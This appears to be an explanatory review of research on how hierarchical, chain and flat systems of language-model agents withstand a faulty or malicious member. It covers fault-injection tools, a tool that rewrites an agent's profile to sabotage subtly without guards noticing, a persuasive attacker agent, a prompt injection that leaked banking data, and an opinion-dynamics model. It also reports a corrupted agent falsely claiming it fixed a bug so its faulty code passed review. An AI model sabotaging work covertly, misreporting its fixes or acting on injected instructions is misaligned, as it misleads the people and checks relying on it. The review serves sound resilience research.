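# How hierarchical, chain and flat systems of language-model agents withstand a corrupted member

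## Agent systems, their topologies and the corrupted member

An agent system is a group of language-model agents that exchange messages to complete a task. Each agent consists of a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word), a role, written instructions and often tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. In a hierarchical system one agent directs the others, in a chain the agents work in sequence, and in a flat system they all confer as equals. Because the agents build on one another's messages, one member that produces wrong or harmful output can damage the whole group's work. Researchers measure this damage by deliberately making one member faulty or malicious and comparing how different arrangements perform.

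### Why designers divide a task among agents

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that turns a language model into an agent. This software converts the model's text into actions, feeds back the results, connects the model to tools and stores earlier exchanges. Many agents run in a loop of writing a plan, acting on it, reading what happened and planning again. Reid and colleagues use "plan" to mean only that the output would count as planning if a person had written it.

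Companies often end up with several agents because their departments automate separately. An agent that handles a new employee's paperwork then needs an IT agent to open accounts and a finance agent to set up payroll. Giving agents separate roles can also improve performance within a single task. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) notes that intellectual property, regulation or security sometimes makes the separation necessary.

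Groups of agents outperform a single agent in some tests, but only modestly. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested six agent systems on programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and the grading of texts. On a scale of 0 to 100, the systems scored about five points higher than a single agent with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, cite other work in which a single agent with the same tools and retrieved text often matched or beat a group at lower cost.

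An agent that relies on other agents also adopts their errors. He, Xing and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that most frameworks for building agent systems let an agent act on the messages it receives without verifying them. A language model treats an incoming message as part of the text it has to continue, whether or not the message is reliable.

### Four arrangements of the same five agents

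Suppose five agents must write and test a program that adds up a shop's daily sales. A planner turns the request into a list of requirements, a designer chooses the program's structure, a coder writes it, a reviewer reads the code and a tester runs it. Real systems are similar. MetaGPT, one of the six systems that Huang and colleagues tested, imitates a software company with five agents, including a product manager, an engineer and a test engineer.

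The topology of a system is the pattern of who sends messages to whom. The five agents could work in any of these arrangements, although papers draw the boundaries between them in different places:

- In a chain, each agent receives the previous agent's output and passes its own to the next. The planner writes to the designer, the designer to the coder, the coder to the reviewer and the reviewer to the tester. There are four links, all of them one-way, so the tester sees the original request only if every earlier agent has passed it along.
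- In a flat system, peers exchange messages with no agent in charge. If each agent reaches every other, the system is fully connected, and five agents then form ten pairs. The tester can ask the planner directly what the shop wanted.
- In a star, all messages pass through one central agent, the hub, and the other agents are leaves. With the planner as hub there are four pairs. The coder cannot show the program to the reviewer except by way of the planner.
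- In a hierarchical system, a higher agent directs or judges the work of others. Often this agent is an orchestrator, which divides the task, assigns the parts to workers and combines their results. If the planner is the orchestrator, it tells the coder what to write, reads the result and decides whether the reviewer should see it or the coder should try again. The workers usually know only their own part of the task.

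### Messages, authority and the final answer

"Star" and "hierarchical" often describe the same system, but "star" refers to which agents exchange messages and "hierarchical" to which agents have authority over others. Moore (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore puts control and communication on separate axes, and observes that a hierarchy may exist in control alone while messages travel freely. For example, the planner may have the final say on every decision while the coder and the reviewer still write to each other directly. Conversely, the planner at the centre of a star may only forward whatever it receives, and that star has the same topology as one whose planner gives commands.

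If the coder goes wrong and produces a harmful program, the reviewer's objection stops the program only if the reviewer has the authority to block it. Hagag and colleagues warn that when the agents that carry out actions come after the agents that judge safety, the safety judgement may be only advisory.

Third, the aggregation rule determines how the system arrives at its final answer. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) lists majority voting, consensus-seeking and a judge agent as the usual strategies. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) describe a system by three separate components: its communication graph, a schedule that fixes which agents speak in each round, and an aggregation mechanism that either combines the agents' outputs or takes the output of one designated agent.

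The aggregation rule alone can determine how much harm a corrupted member does. Suppose the five agents form a fully connected flat system and vote on whether the program is ready for release. A corrupted coder has one vote in five, so it must persuade at least two other agents. If the designers instead take the coder's last message as the system's answer, the same corrupted coder, sending the same messages to the same agents, needs nobody's agreement.

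Published systems combine topologies with different aggregation rules, and their labels don't show which rule is used. In *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026), a separate agent called the Final Decision Maker reads all the answers after the last round and gives the output, however the other agents are linked, so even a group of peers has one agent above it. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) pairs its decentralised topology with a mechanical vote and its centralised topology with an agent that summarises the specialists' work and resolves their conflicts, so comparing the two changes both the message pattern and the aggregation rule. In the centralised designs of *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the hub's output becomes the group's decision.

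For any experiment, it therefore helps to know which agent the researchers corrupted and which agent delivered the final result. Huang and colleagues list the two separately. In MetaGPT, they corrupted the engineer, and the test engineer delivered the final result. In a debate system, they corrupted one of the two debaters, and a judge delivered the result.

### How a member becomes corrupted

A corrupted member is an agent whose outputs are wrong or harmful, whatever the cause. Experimenters usually study corruption through fault injection, in which they deliberately introduce an error into an agent or a message and measure its effect. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes the method as a long-standing practice in the engineering of dependable systems. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that many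 faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system.

The most ordinary cause of corruption is an accidental error. Reid and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". The purchasing agent accepts the figure and places rush orders for ten times the material needed, and the production and shipping agents base their plans on the same number. Cemri and colleagues, as summarised by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, identified 14 kinds of such failure in more than 1,600 recorded runs and grouped them under poor system design, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking of results.

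Huang and colleagues built a tool called AutoInject to imitate a clumsy agent. It intercepts an agent's message, selects some of the lines and has a language model replace them with erroneous ones. The experimenters set the share of messages to alter and the share of lines to alter in each. By default, the tool alters every message from the chosen agent and a fifth of the lines in each. The coder's program for the shop might then start its loop at 1 instead of 0 and leave out the first sale of the day, an error that does not stop the program from running.

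Corruption can also come from an agent's instructions. Every agent has a profile, a text that sets out its role and behavior, and someone with access can rewrite it. Huang and colleagues imitate this with a second tool, AutoTransform. It works out the agent's task from the profile, lists ways the agent could make mistakes without the other agents noticing, and writes a new profile that includes them while keeping the agent's normal functions. This method is more realistic but gives the experimenters less control, because the agent decides where to put the errors and how many to make.

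A message may go wrong in transit even when its sender works properly. Zhou and colleagues study this case with software that intercepts messages between agents and deletes them, delays them, removes part of them, changes their content or replaces them with outdated ones. The agents' models and tools stay unchanged. In one run, a message lost three required pieces of evidence but remained readable, and the verifying agent accepted it. To the receiver, such a message looks the same as one from a corrupted sender.

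Finally, an attacker may take control of a member. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) simulate this by prompting one agent to press a false answer on its peers in an authoritative, persuasive tone and never give way. Their attacker can act only through conversation and cannot rewrite the other agents' instructions, add or cut links, or speak out of turn. Other routes into an agent identified by He and colleagues include a language model with a hidden trigger and a tool that returns poisoned data.

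Hagag and colleagues tested how different arrangements of agents respond to a malicious user. Every agent had its proper instructions, and the harmful request came from the user who gave the system its task. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence of how an arrangement responds to a corrupted member.

### A lasting fault and a single false message

A review step that easily corrects an accidental error may fail against a coder controlled by an attacker. If a line is lost from an honest coder's message, the reviewer reports that the program does not run, and the coder fixes the problem by sending the complete version. A hostile coder would answer the same report with another defective program and perhaps a confident explanation of why it is correct.

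Experiments differ in whether they corrupt an agent in some rounds or in all of them. Chataigner and colleagues replace selected responses with prepared, biased ones. The agent answers normally in the remaining rounds, although the prepared response stays in its history and may influence what it writes next. Zhou and colleagues likewise apply one fault in each run. In the experiments of Abedini and colleagues, the attacker keeps its false opinion in every round.

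The injection method does not determine how long the corruption lasts. With its default settings, AutoInject corrupts every message the chosen agent sends, which amounts to lasting corruption even though the agent's instructions are sound. AutoTransform permanently changes the instructions, but Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 agents gradually stopped making errors as other agents asked for corrections, because the newer requests displaced the older instructions. GPT-4o agents followed the faulty instructions more reliably.

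### Measuring the damage

The simplest measure is the performance drop, which is the intact system's score minus its score with a corrupted member. One chain that Huang and colleagues tested has an analyst, a coder and a tester. It solved 76.2% of a set of programming problems when all three worked properly and 43.3% when AutoTransform had rewritten the coder's profile, a drop of 32.9 percentage points. Resilience is the share of its intact score that a system keeps, here 43.3 / 76.2, or about 57%. The two measures can rank systems differently, because a system that solves few problems when intact has few points to lose.

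An average score can also hide changes that cancel out. If a corrupted coder makes the system fail on fifteen problems it used to solve but succeed, by luck, on five it used to fail, the score falls by only ten problems. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by pairing every faulty run with a clean run of the same task, model and arrangement. Among the pairs in which the clean run succeeded, they count how often the faulty run failed, which they call clean-conditional loss.

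In studies with an attacker, researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of runs in which the attacker's intended outcome occurs. That outcome varies between studies, from a single harmful action to a false opinion that most of the group adopts. The rate can be high while performance hardly suffers, so measuring performance alone can miss an attack. He and colleagues tested a two-agent system on banking tasks, with one agent planning and the other executing, both running on GPT-5-mini. When they inserted malicious instructions after the executing agent had done its work, the attack leaked private data in about 96% of runs, but the system still completed about 88% of its users' tasks.

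### The disagreement

Researchers using these methods have reached incompatible conclusions. Some find hierarchical systems the most resilient, while others find that the central agent is a system's weakest point. Some favour flat systems, and others find that the arrangement matters less than the models the agents run on and the checks they apply to each other's work. The experiments also differ in where they place the corrupted agent, what the orchestrator can check and what they count as damage.

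## The case that a hierarchy is the most resilient

The main evidence for hierarchy comes from experiments in which Huang and colleagues corrupted one agent at a time in two chains, two flat systems and two hierarchical systems. On a scale of 0 to 100, the hierarchical systems lost 5.5 points on average, the flat systems 10.5 and the chains 23.7. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Resilience of Multi-Agent Systems with Malicious Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), ranked the three structures in the same order. Huang and colleagues end the published version by advising designers to build hierarchical systems, and add that people commonly organise their work this way.

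### Six systems and four tasks

Huang and colleagues used six systems that other researchers had published. The two chains are MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, and Self-collaboration, in which an analyst, a coder and a tester work in sequence.

The two flat systems are Camel and Solo Performance Prompting (SPP). Camel has only two agents. A "User" gives one instruction at a time and an "Assistant" carries it out, until the User declares the task finished. In SPP, a single language model plays three characters who work on the problem together.

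In the first hierarchical system, Multi-Agent Debate (MAD), two debaters each write and defend an answer, and a judge decides. In the second, AgentVerse, a leading agent recruits experts for the problem, a solver produces a solution, and a critic checks it. If the critic finds a mistake, it suggests how to correct the solution and which experts to recruit next.

The systems worked on four tasks:

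- Programming: 164 short problems in the language Python. The score is the share of problems for which the system's program passes the tests.
- Arithmetic: 50 problems with a hidden trap, so that the obvious calculation gives the wrong answer.
- Translation: 100 Chinese sentences with ambiguous words, to be put into English. One Chinese phrase literally means "pull into water" but refers to drawing someone into wrongdoing. A program scores each translation by its closeness to a reference translation.
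- Text evaluation: 80 pairs of answers from two early chatbots, ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B. The system decides which answer is better, and the score is the share of its verdicts that agree with human ones.

Self-collaboration and SPP ran only on programming because their designs are too closely tied to that task, so MetaGPT is the only chain and Camel is the only flat system in the other three tasks.

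Every agent in a system ran on the same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. The experimenters set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, to zero. They did not tell the sound agents that another agent was faulty.

### Rewriting the agent or rewriting its messages

AutoTransform, the tool that rewrites an agent's profile, is a set of instructions to a language model. The instructions describe guards who watch everything the agent produces but never read its profile, so the new profile can call for sabotage openly, but the errors it calls for have to be subtle.

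AutoInject alters the agent's messages and leaves its profile unchanged. Huang and colleagues call the share of messages it alters P_m and the share of lines it alters in each of those messages P_e. Their product is the share of all the agent's lines that are wrong. With the default settings, P_m = 1 and P_e = 0.2, this is one line in five. Lowering P_m to 0.2 reduces it to one line in 25.

The kind of error depends on the task. In arithmetic, the tool changes a step of the calculation. In text evaluation, it reverses the meaning of a sentence, turning praise for a comprehensive answer into a complaint that it is one-sided. Huang and colleagues sorted 80 errors that the tool had put into programs and found 23 mistakes in indexing or ranges, 20 in calculation and 12 in logic. Six of the 80 made the program run forever.

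The tool never alters the message that contains the final result. If it did, it could spoil an answer after every agent had finished checking it, and no system could recover.

### The losses by model and method

The headline figures are averages over four conditions, since each of the two models ran with each of the two tools. The losses in points were:

| Model and tool | Chains | Flat systems | Hierarchical systems |
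|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, AutoTransform | 17.4 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-3.5, AutoInject | 17.4 | 14.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o, AutoTransform | 37.1 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o, AutoInject | 23.0 | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| Average | 23.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

The hierarchical systems lost the fewest points in all four conditions. The three structures had similar scores when intact, 53 to 56 points with GPT-3.5 and 67 to 68 with GPT-4o, so a lower starting score does not explain the smaller losses. The order by resilience is the same. On average, the hierarchical systems kept about 91% of their intact score, the flat systems 82% and the chains 62%.

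The hierarchy's advantage over flat systems is smaller and less steady than its advantage over chains. With AutoInject, the gap between flat and hierarchical systems was 9.2 points on GPT-3.5 but only 3.2 on GPT-4o. With AutoTransform, it hardly changed, going from 4.0 to 3.6. Chains did worse on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5 under both tools. One likely reason for the chains' decline under AutoTransform is that GPT-4o agents follow faulty instructions more reliably than GPT-3.5 agents.

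Huang and colleagues expect other models to give much the same results. The three structures ranked in the same order with both models they tested, but the gaps differed in size, and both models are now old. A designer choosing between a flat and a hierarchical system today can't infer from these figures that the remaining gap would persist with a current model.

### Several versions of the same answer

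Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' resilience to a higher agent that receives several answers to the same question. In MAD, both debaters write a complete program. If one debater is corrupted, the judge still gets a sound program from the other. A judge that would have missed the error in a single program can see that the two differ and look for the reason.

The tester at the end of a chain receives one program and has nothing to compare it with. Huang and colleagues add that messages in a chain travel only one way. Agents in a flat system can object to each other's work, but no leader supervises them or selects the best result.

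The programming scores can be used to test this explanation for each system. The table below gives results for GPT-3.5 with AutoInject altering every message from the corrupted agent. "Light" means the tool changed a fifth of the lines in each message, and "heavy" means it changed three fifths.

| System | Structure | Intact score | Light | Share kept | Heavy | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
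| MetaGPT | Chain | 50.0 | 26.8 | 54% | 6.7 | 13% |
| Self-collaboration | Chain | 76.2 | 40.9 | 54% | 18.3 | 24% |
| Camel | Flat | 62.2 | 29.3 | 47% | 10.4 | 17% |
| SPP | Flat | 65.2 | 34.8 | 53% | 15.9 | 24% |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 62.2 | 53.7 | 86% | 47.4 | 76% |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 72.6 | 49.4 | 68% | 37.8 | 52% |

The heavy condition provides the study's best evidence for hierarchy. Both hierarchical systems kept more than half of their intact score, while the other four each kept less than a quarter. All six systems performed the single task used in this comparison, so it is not affected by the absence of two of them from the other tasks.

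However, the two hierarchical systems differed considerably. In the light condition, MAD lost 8.5 points and AgentVerse lost 23.2, the same as MetaGPT, a chain. But AgentVerse started from a higher score than MetaGPT, so it kept a larger share of it.

Huang and colleagues' explanation fits MAD better than AgentVerse. MAD's judge always receives two complete answers, while AgentVerse's critic, at least in the instructions for the arithmetic task, receives one solution and checks whether it is right. MAD did better than AgentVerse, as expected if comparing rival answers is what protects a system.

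This supports the proposed mechanism but limits what a designer can conclude from it. The protection may come from having two agents do the same work, and only partly from placing a third agent above them. A flat group could also duplicate work if every member wrote a whole program and the group then voted. Camel doesn't do this, so we can't tell from the experiment how such a group would compare with a judge and two debaters.

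On programming alone, the flat systems were also no better than the chains. In the light condition, the flat systems lost an average of 31.7 points, the chains 29.3 and the hierarchical systems 15.9. The flat systems' second place in the overall ranking therefore depends on other conditions and on other tasks, which compare one flat system with one chain.

### Which tasks and errors do the most damage

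Averaged over both models and both tools, the systems lost 14.3 points on programming, 7.6 on arithmetic, 1.9 on translation and 0.5 on text evaluation. Huang and colleagues attribute the differences to how rigorous the tasks are. One wrong line can make a whole program fail, whereas a translation with one clumsy phrase is still mostly right. The other agents often overlook errors in translation and text evaluation because these tasks have no strict standard of correctness, but these errors lower the system's score only slightly.

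The averages therefore combine tasks where a corrupted agent does serious harm with tasks where it does almost none. They also combine percentages of correct answers with a measure of similarity between translations. A designer of a programming system would learn more from the programming scores than from the figure of 5.5.

The losses by task are hard to reconcile with the losses by structure. For GPT-4o with AutoTransform, the average loss is about 18 points over the three structures but about 6 over the four tasks. Averages of the same runs shouldn't differ that much, so the two sets of figures probably cover different sets of systems. This mainly casts doubt on the chains' loss of 37.1 points. Without that condition, the chains still lose the most, with an average loss of 19.3 points.

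For programming, Huang and colleagues also compared syntactic errors, which break the language's rules (a missing colon, for instance), with semantic errors, which leave a program that runs but gives the wrong result. With GPT-3.5, the six systems averaged 64.7 when intact, 47.8 with syntactic errors and 39.2 with semantic ones. Language models are trained on a great deal of code, nearly all of it well formed, so they easily detect a missing colon, but an agent has to understand what a program is for to notice that a loop starts at the wrong number.

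The effect of syntactic errors depended heavily on a system's tools. Self-collaboration, a chain, scored 76.2 without these errors and 75.6 with them, because an external compiler at the end of the chain rejects malformed code. AgentVerse, a hierarchy, fell from 72.6 to 43.3. Its critic protected it from these errors far less than the compiler protected Self-collaboration.

Huang and colleagues then varied the two rates of AutoInject. They started with one message in five and one line in five altered, and the six systems averaged 60.6. Doubling the share of altered messages lowered the score to 52.9, about the same as the 53.1 that resulted from doubling the share of altered lines. Tripling the share of messages lowered the score further, to 47.5, but tripling the share of lines left it at 53.8.

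They conclude that the number of faulty messages matters more than the number of errors in each, because a message full of errors attracts attention. Three systems, MetaGPT, Self-collaboration and MAD, scored higher when the share of altered lines rose from 40% to 60%, because the other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. Asking for corrections helps only if the next message is likely to be sound. When the tool altered every message, the average score fell from 39.2 to 29.9 and then to 22.8 as the share of altered lines rose, presumably because the corrected versions went through the same tool.

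A corrupted agent can also get faulty work approved by falsely claiming to have fixed it. In one example, a function had to track a bank balance and report whether it ever fell below zero, but one line returned "false" where it should have returned "true". When a second agent pointed to a bug in that line, the corrupted agent left the line unchanged and added a comment saying it had corrected the bug. The second agent then approved the program. According to Huang and colleagues, such comments misled all six systems, including the two hierarchical ones.

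Longer conversations did not help either. In Camel with a corrupted agent, runs that produced a correct program averaged 8.9 rounds, while failed runs averaged 11.6. The agents used more rounds on the harder problems but still did not solve them.

### When an added error improves the result

In some runs, a system did better with injected errors than without them. MAD's programming score rose from 62.2 to 67.1 when AutoInject added syntactic errors. The 2024 version also reports that Camel's score on text evaluation rose from 43.8 to 49.5.

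Huang and colleagues give two explanations. One is that an obvious error makes the agents recheck work they would otherwise have accepted. In a Camel run, the Assistant wrote a Fibonacci function with the wrong value for the first number, and AutoInject then put a second mistake just below. The User noticed only the injected mistake and asked for a correction, but the Assistant corrected both.

The other explanation applies to debates. Agents that run on the same model tend to reason alike, so two debaters may repeat the same arguments to each other without making progress. An error introduced from outside interrupts the repetition and makes them consider other answers.

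These gains make it harder to use MAD as evidence for hierarchy. MAD's loss may be small partly because injected errors sometimes helped, and the average score doesn't separate those cases from ones in which the judge rejected a bad answer. The gains also depend on other agents being able to spot the errors. Huang and colleagues observed the gains with AutoInject but not with AutoTransform, whose errors come from the agent itself and are meant to escape notice.

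### Corrupting the agent that gives the instructions

In the main comparison, the corrupted agent is always one that does the work, such as a coder, a debater or a solver. The judge in MAD is never corrupted. The result therefore applies to a sound higher agent with a corrupted subordinate. The comparison does not test what happens when an attacker takes over the higher agent.

In a smaller test, Huang and colleagues corrupted either the agents that hand out tasks in Camel and MetaGPT or the agents that carry them out, and compared the resulting programming scores. Camel scored 25.3 with a corrupted User and 29.3 with a corrupted Assistant. MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a corrupted product manager and 26.8 with a corrupted engineer.

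The corrupted task-giver did more harm in both systems. Huang and colleagues reason that the agent controlling the broad direction of the work has more influence on the outcome. Camel's Assistant, whose role is to follow instructions, has trouble recognising bad ones.

The differences are small, about seven problems out of 164 in Camel and eight in MetaGPT, and they may not come from the agents' positions. The paper describes the test as using AutoTransform, but the scores for the two corrupted workers, 29.3 and 26.8, are the same as the AutoInject scores it reports elsewhere. If the comparison used AutoTransform on the task-givers and AutoInject on the workers, the choice of tool could explain some or all of the gap.

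The study classes structures by the direction of their messages, so it counts neither system as hierarchical, even though Camel's User gives all the orders. The test therefore gives a reason to worry about a corrupted orchestrator, but it does not measure how much damage one would do in the systems that performed best.

### Differences other than structure

A comparison of six complete systems can't isolate the effect of structure, because the systems differ in many other ways, including the corrupted agent's share of the group. Camel has two agents, so corrupting one leaves only one sound agent to object. Corrupting a debater in MAD leaves two sound agents, and AgentVerse still has three after one is corrupted.

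The final answer also comes from the sound judge in MAD but from the corrupted Assistant in Camel. Camel's instructions for programming require the Assistant to copy out the program it has just written, word for word, once the User declares the task finished. Any error the User has missed therefore ends up in the final answer. A different closing instruction, such as a request to reread the program first, might have made Camel more resilient without changing who sends messages to whom.

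Unlike the others, SPP uses one model to play all its characters. Its corrupted member is therefore one of that model's roles, which is quite different from a separate agent that an attacker has taken over.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their comparison mixes the effects of structure with those of prompts. No single set of roles would suit every structure, since a flat system has no leader to write a profile for. They therefore kept each system as its developers had released it and used two systems for each structure, hoping the peculiarities would partly cancel out. However, they also rewrote prompts so that MetaGPT, Camel, MAD and AgentVerse could handle all four tasks. With two systems in each group, and only one in some tasks, an unusual system strongly affects the average. MAD is one such system on programming, where its loss was about a third of AgentVerse's.

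A cleaner test would keep the agents, their roles and the final aggregation rule the same and change only the links between them. The advantage of the six-system comparison is that it tests designs people had built and tuned. It supports the claim that MAD and AgentVerse tolerated a bad worker better than the other four systems. The broader claim that hierarchy was the reason rests mainly on the explanation about rival answers.

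### Three sets of headline figures

The figures for the three structures changed as the paper went through its versions, and readers may meet any of them in later work:

| Version | Hierarchical | The other two structures |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 version | 23.6% | 46.4% and 49.8% |
| Later draft | 9.2% | 26.0% and 31.2% |
| Published version, 2025 | 5.5 | 10.5 and 23.7 |

The figures in the later draft and the published version differ mostly because the measure changed. The draft gives relative losses for one condition, GPT-3.5 with AutoInject. The hierarchical systems' score fell from 53.00 to 48.12 in that condition, a relative loss of 9.2%. The same calculation gives 26.0% for the flat systems and 31.2% for the chains. The published abstract gives losses in points, averaged over both models and both tools, but it uses a percent sign, which makes them look like relative losses. The paper's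 conclusion still gives relative losses for the hierarchical systems with GPT-3.5, which are 12.1% with AutoTransform and 9.2% with AutoInject.

A change of measure doesn't explain the earlier drop, because the 2024 version by Huang and colleagues also reports relative losses with GPT-3.5. For the hierarchical systems, these were 23.6% with AutoTransform and 22.6% with AutoInject. Both had fallen by about half or more in the later draft, so the underlying scores must have changed. The ranking of the structures stayed the same, which counts in its favor. The size of the hierarchy's advantage is much less certain, and "hierarchical systems lose only about 5%" is a poor summary of the evidence.

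### Two remedies for the weaker structures

Huang and colleagues also added two remedies to Self-collaboration and Camel to try to make these weaker structures more resilient. The first, the Challenger, is an instruction in each agent's profile to judge whether each incoming message contains deliberate errors before starting its own work. Many agents otherwise carry out their own part of the task and ignore mistakes in other parts, even though they run on the same model as the other agents and could often recognise those mistakes.

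The second remedy, the Inspector, is an extra agent that intercepts every message. It reads the conversation so far, decides whether the new message contains deliberate errors and, if so, rewrites it before passing it on.

The programming scores of Self-collaboration with GPT-3.5 were:

| Condition | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents sound | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
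| Coder corrupted by AutoTransform | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Coder's messages altered by AutoInject | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The best result in the table is the source of the paper's claim that the remedies recover up to 96.4%. AutoTransform had cost the system 76.2 − 43.3 = 32.9 points, and the two remedies together won back 75.0 − 43.3 = 31.7 of them:

(75.0 − 43.3) / (76.2 − 43.3) = 31.7 / 32.9 = 96.4%

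This figure is the share of the lost score that was recovered, though in their abstract Huang and colleagues describe it as the share of errors recovered. The agents may have left some errors uncorrected and still passed the tests. With AutoInject, the same calculation gives 93.2%. In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues say more modestly that the remedies recover part of the performance.

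Each remedy also worked well alone. The Challenger recovered 83% of the loss from AutoTransform and 88% of the loss from AutoInject, and the Inspector recovered 95% and 76%. When no agent was corrupted, the Challenger lowered the system's score by 1.6 points, perhaps because agents objected to correct work, but using both remedies together did not lower it.

These results probably overstate somewhat how well the remedies work. Every agent reads in the Challenger's text that a "vicious agent" is taking part and will deliberately produce errors, and the Inspector reads in its instructions that there may be several. In the runs without a remedy, the sound agents had no such warning. Some of the recovery may therefore come from the warning itself, which the operator of a real system would often not know to give.

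Even so, the size of the recovery weakens the case for choosing a hierarchy for its resilience alone. On this task and with this model, Self-collaboration, a chain, scored 73.8 or 75.0, depending on the tool, with both remedies and a corrupted coder. Both hierarchical systems scored lower even with every agent sound, AgentVerse at 72.6 and MAD at 62.2. Huang and colleagues did not add the remedies to AgentVerse or MAD, which might also have improved.

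The Inspector also becomes a central agent on which the rest of the chain depends, because it reads every message and can rewrite it. It worked properly in these runs, but an attacker who controlled it could have altered everything the other agents received.

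## The case that the central agent is the weakest point

Abedini and colleagues placed one attacker at different positions in a group of six agents that discussed multiple-choice questions. The attack success rate was 0.65 with the attacker at the hub of a star, 0.33 in a fully connected group and 0.24 with the attacker on a leaf of the star. Huang and colleagues did not test a corrupted hub in their hierarchical systems.

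Abedini and colleagues also explain the order of these three figures with a mathematical model of how opinions spread. In the model, an attacker at the hub has the most influence and an attacker at a leaf has the least, for any group of three or more agents.

### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

The model comes from research on how people in groups change their minds. Its simplest forerunner is the DeGroot model, in which everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them. In a connected group, this averaging ends in agreement, as *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020) explains. In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added stubbornness, so that the opinion a person held before the discussion continues to influence their later opinions.

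For a language-model agent, an opinion is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible answers. It is enough to follow one of these, the probability b that the agent gives to the attacker's false answer. In each round, the agent's new opinion is a mixture of its opinion before the discussion, its opinion in the last round and the average opinion of its neighbours:

b(t+1) = γ·s + (1 − γ)·α·b(t) + (1 − γ)(1 − α)·Σ w_j·b_j(t)

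- b(t) is the agent's opinion in round t, and b_j(t) is the opinion of its neighbour j in that round.
- s is the agent's opinion before it has heard from anyone.
- γ is its stubbornness, the weight from 0 to 1 that it gives to s.
- α is its resistance to peers. Of the weight left over after s, the agent gives the share α to its own latest opinion and the rest to its neighbours.
- w_j is its trust in neighbour j, meaning the share of its attention that j receives. The shares of all its neighbours add up to 1, and Σ stands for the sum over those neighbours.

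With γ = 1/3 and α = 1/2, each of the three ingredients has a weight of one third. If an agent starts at 0 and its neighbours' average stays at 0.6, the agent moves to 0.2 in the first round and 0.27 in the second, then eventually settles at 0.3.

The agents read each other's arguments and state new probabilities without using the equation, which Abedini and colleagues fit to those probabilities afterwards.

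### Why one agent that never yields converts the others

Suppose every sound agent has γ = 0, so it gives its starting opinion no extra weight in later rounds. Without an attacker, such agents come to agree on a weighted average of their starting opinions. With an attacker that has α = 1 and so repeats the same opinion in every round, all the sound agents end up with the attacker's opinion, however little they trust it.

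To see why, suppose the group had settled while at least one sound agent still disagreed with the attacker. Take the sound agent whose opinion is furthest from the attacker's. None of its neighbours is further away, so averaging would move it towards the attacker unless they were all equally far away. The same must then be true of each neighbour's neighbours, and so on along the links. But the links eventually reach the attacker, whose distance is zero. The group can therefore settle only on the attacker's opinion.

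The attacker's place in the network affects how long this takes. Suppose six agents have α = 1/2 and trust their neighbours equally, and the attacker stays at 1 while the others start at 0. After ten rounds, the sound agents are above 0.99 if the attacker is the hub, but at 0.65 if the group is fully connected. If the attacker is a leaf, the hub is at 0.45 and the other leaves are at 0.38.

### How attachment to a first opinion prevents this

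When γ is above zero, each round restores part of the opinion the agent started with. The attacker keeps pulling, but the agent settles at a point where the two pulls balance. Setting b(t+1) equal to b(t) in the equation gives this settled opinion:

b = (1 − ψ)·s + ψ·Σ w_j·b_j, where ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − α + γα)

An agent's susceptibility, ψ, is the weight of its peers' opinions in its settled opinion. The agent with weights of one third has ψ = 0.5, so it settled halfway between 0 and its neighbours' 0.6. If γ is zero, ψ is 1 whatever the value of α, so an agent that is only slow to change its opinion delays the attacker but does not stop it.

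*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar contrast in groups without an attacker, using newer language models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents slightly distorted their opinions when passing them on in words. Among agents with no attachment to their first opinions, these distortions compounded into a confident but wrong consensus, whereas attached agents stayed close to the expected result.

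The drawback of attachment is that stubborn agents also resist good arguments. Abedini and colleagues point out that stubbornness increases an agent's influence, so an uncorrupted but incompetent agent that holds firm can pull the group away from the right answer.

### The attacker's share of the final opinion

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, each agent's settled opinion is a weighted average of the opinions all the agents started with, a general result that *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) sets out. The group's average opinion is therefore also a weighted average of the starting opinions. The attacker's share is the weight of its own starting opinion in that group average. For a group of N agents, in which the sound agents all have susceptibility ψ and give the attacker trust w, the shares are:

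- Hub: 1/N + ((N − 1)/N)·ψ
- Fully connected: 1/N + ((N − 1)/N)·ψw / (1 − ψ(1 − w))
- Leaf: 1/N + (ψw/N)·(1 + (N − 2)ψ) / (1 − ψ²(1 − w))

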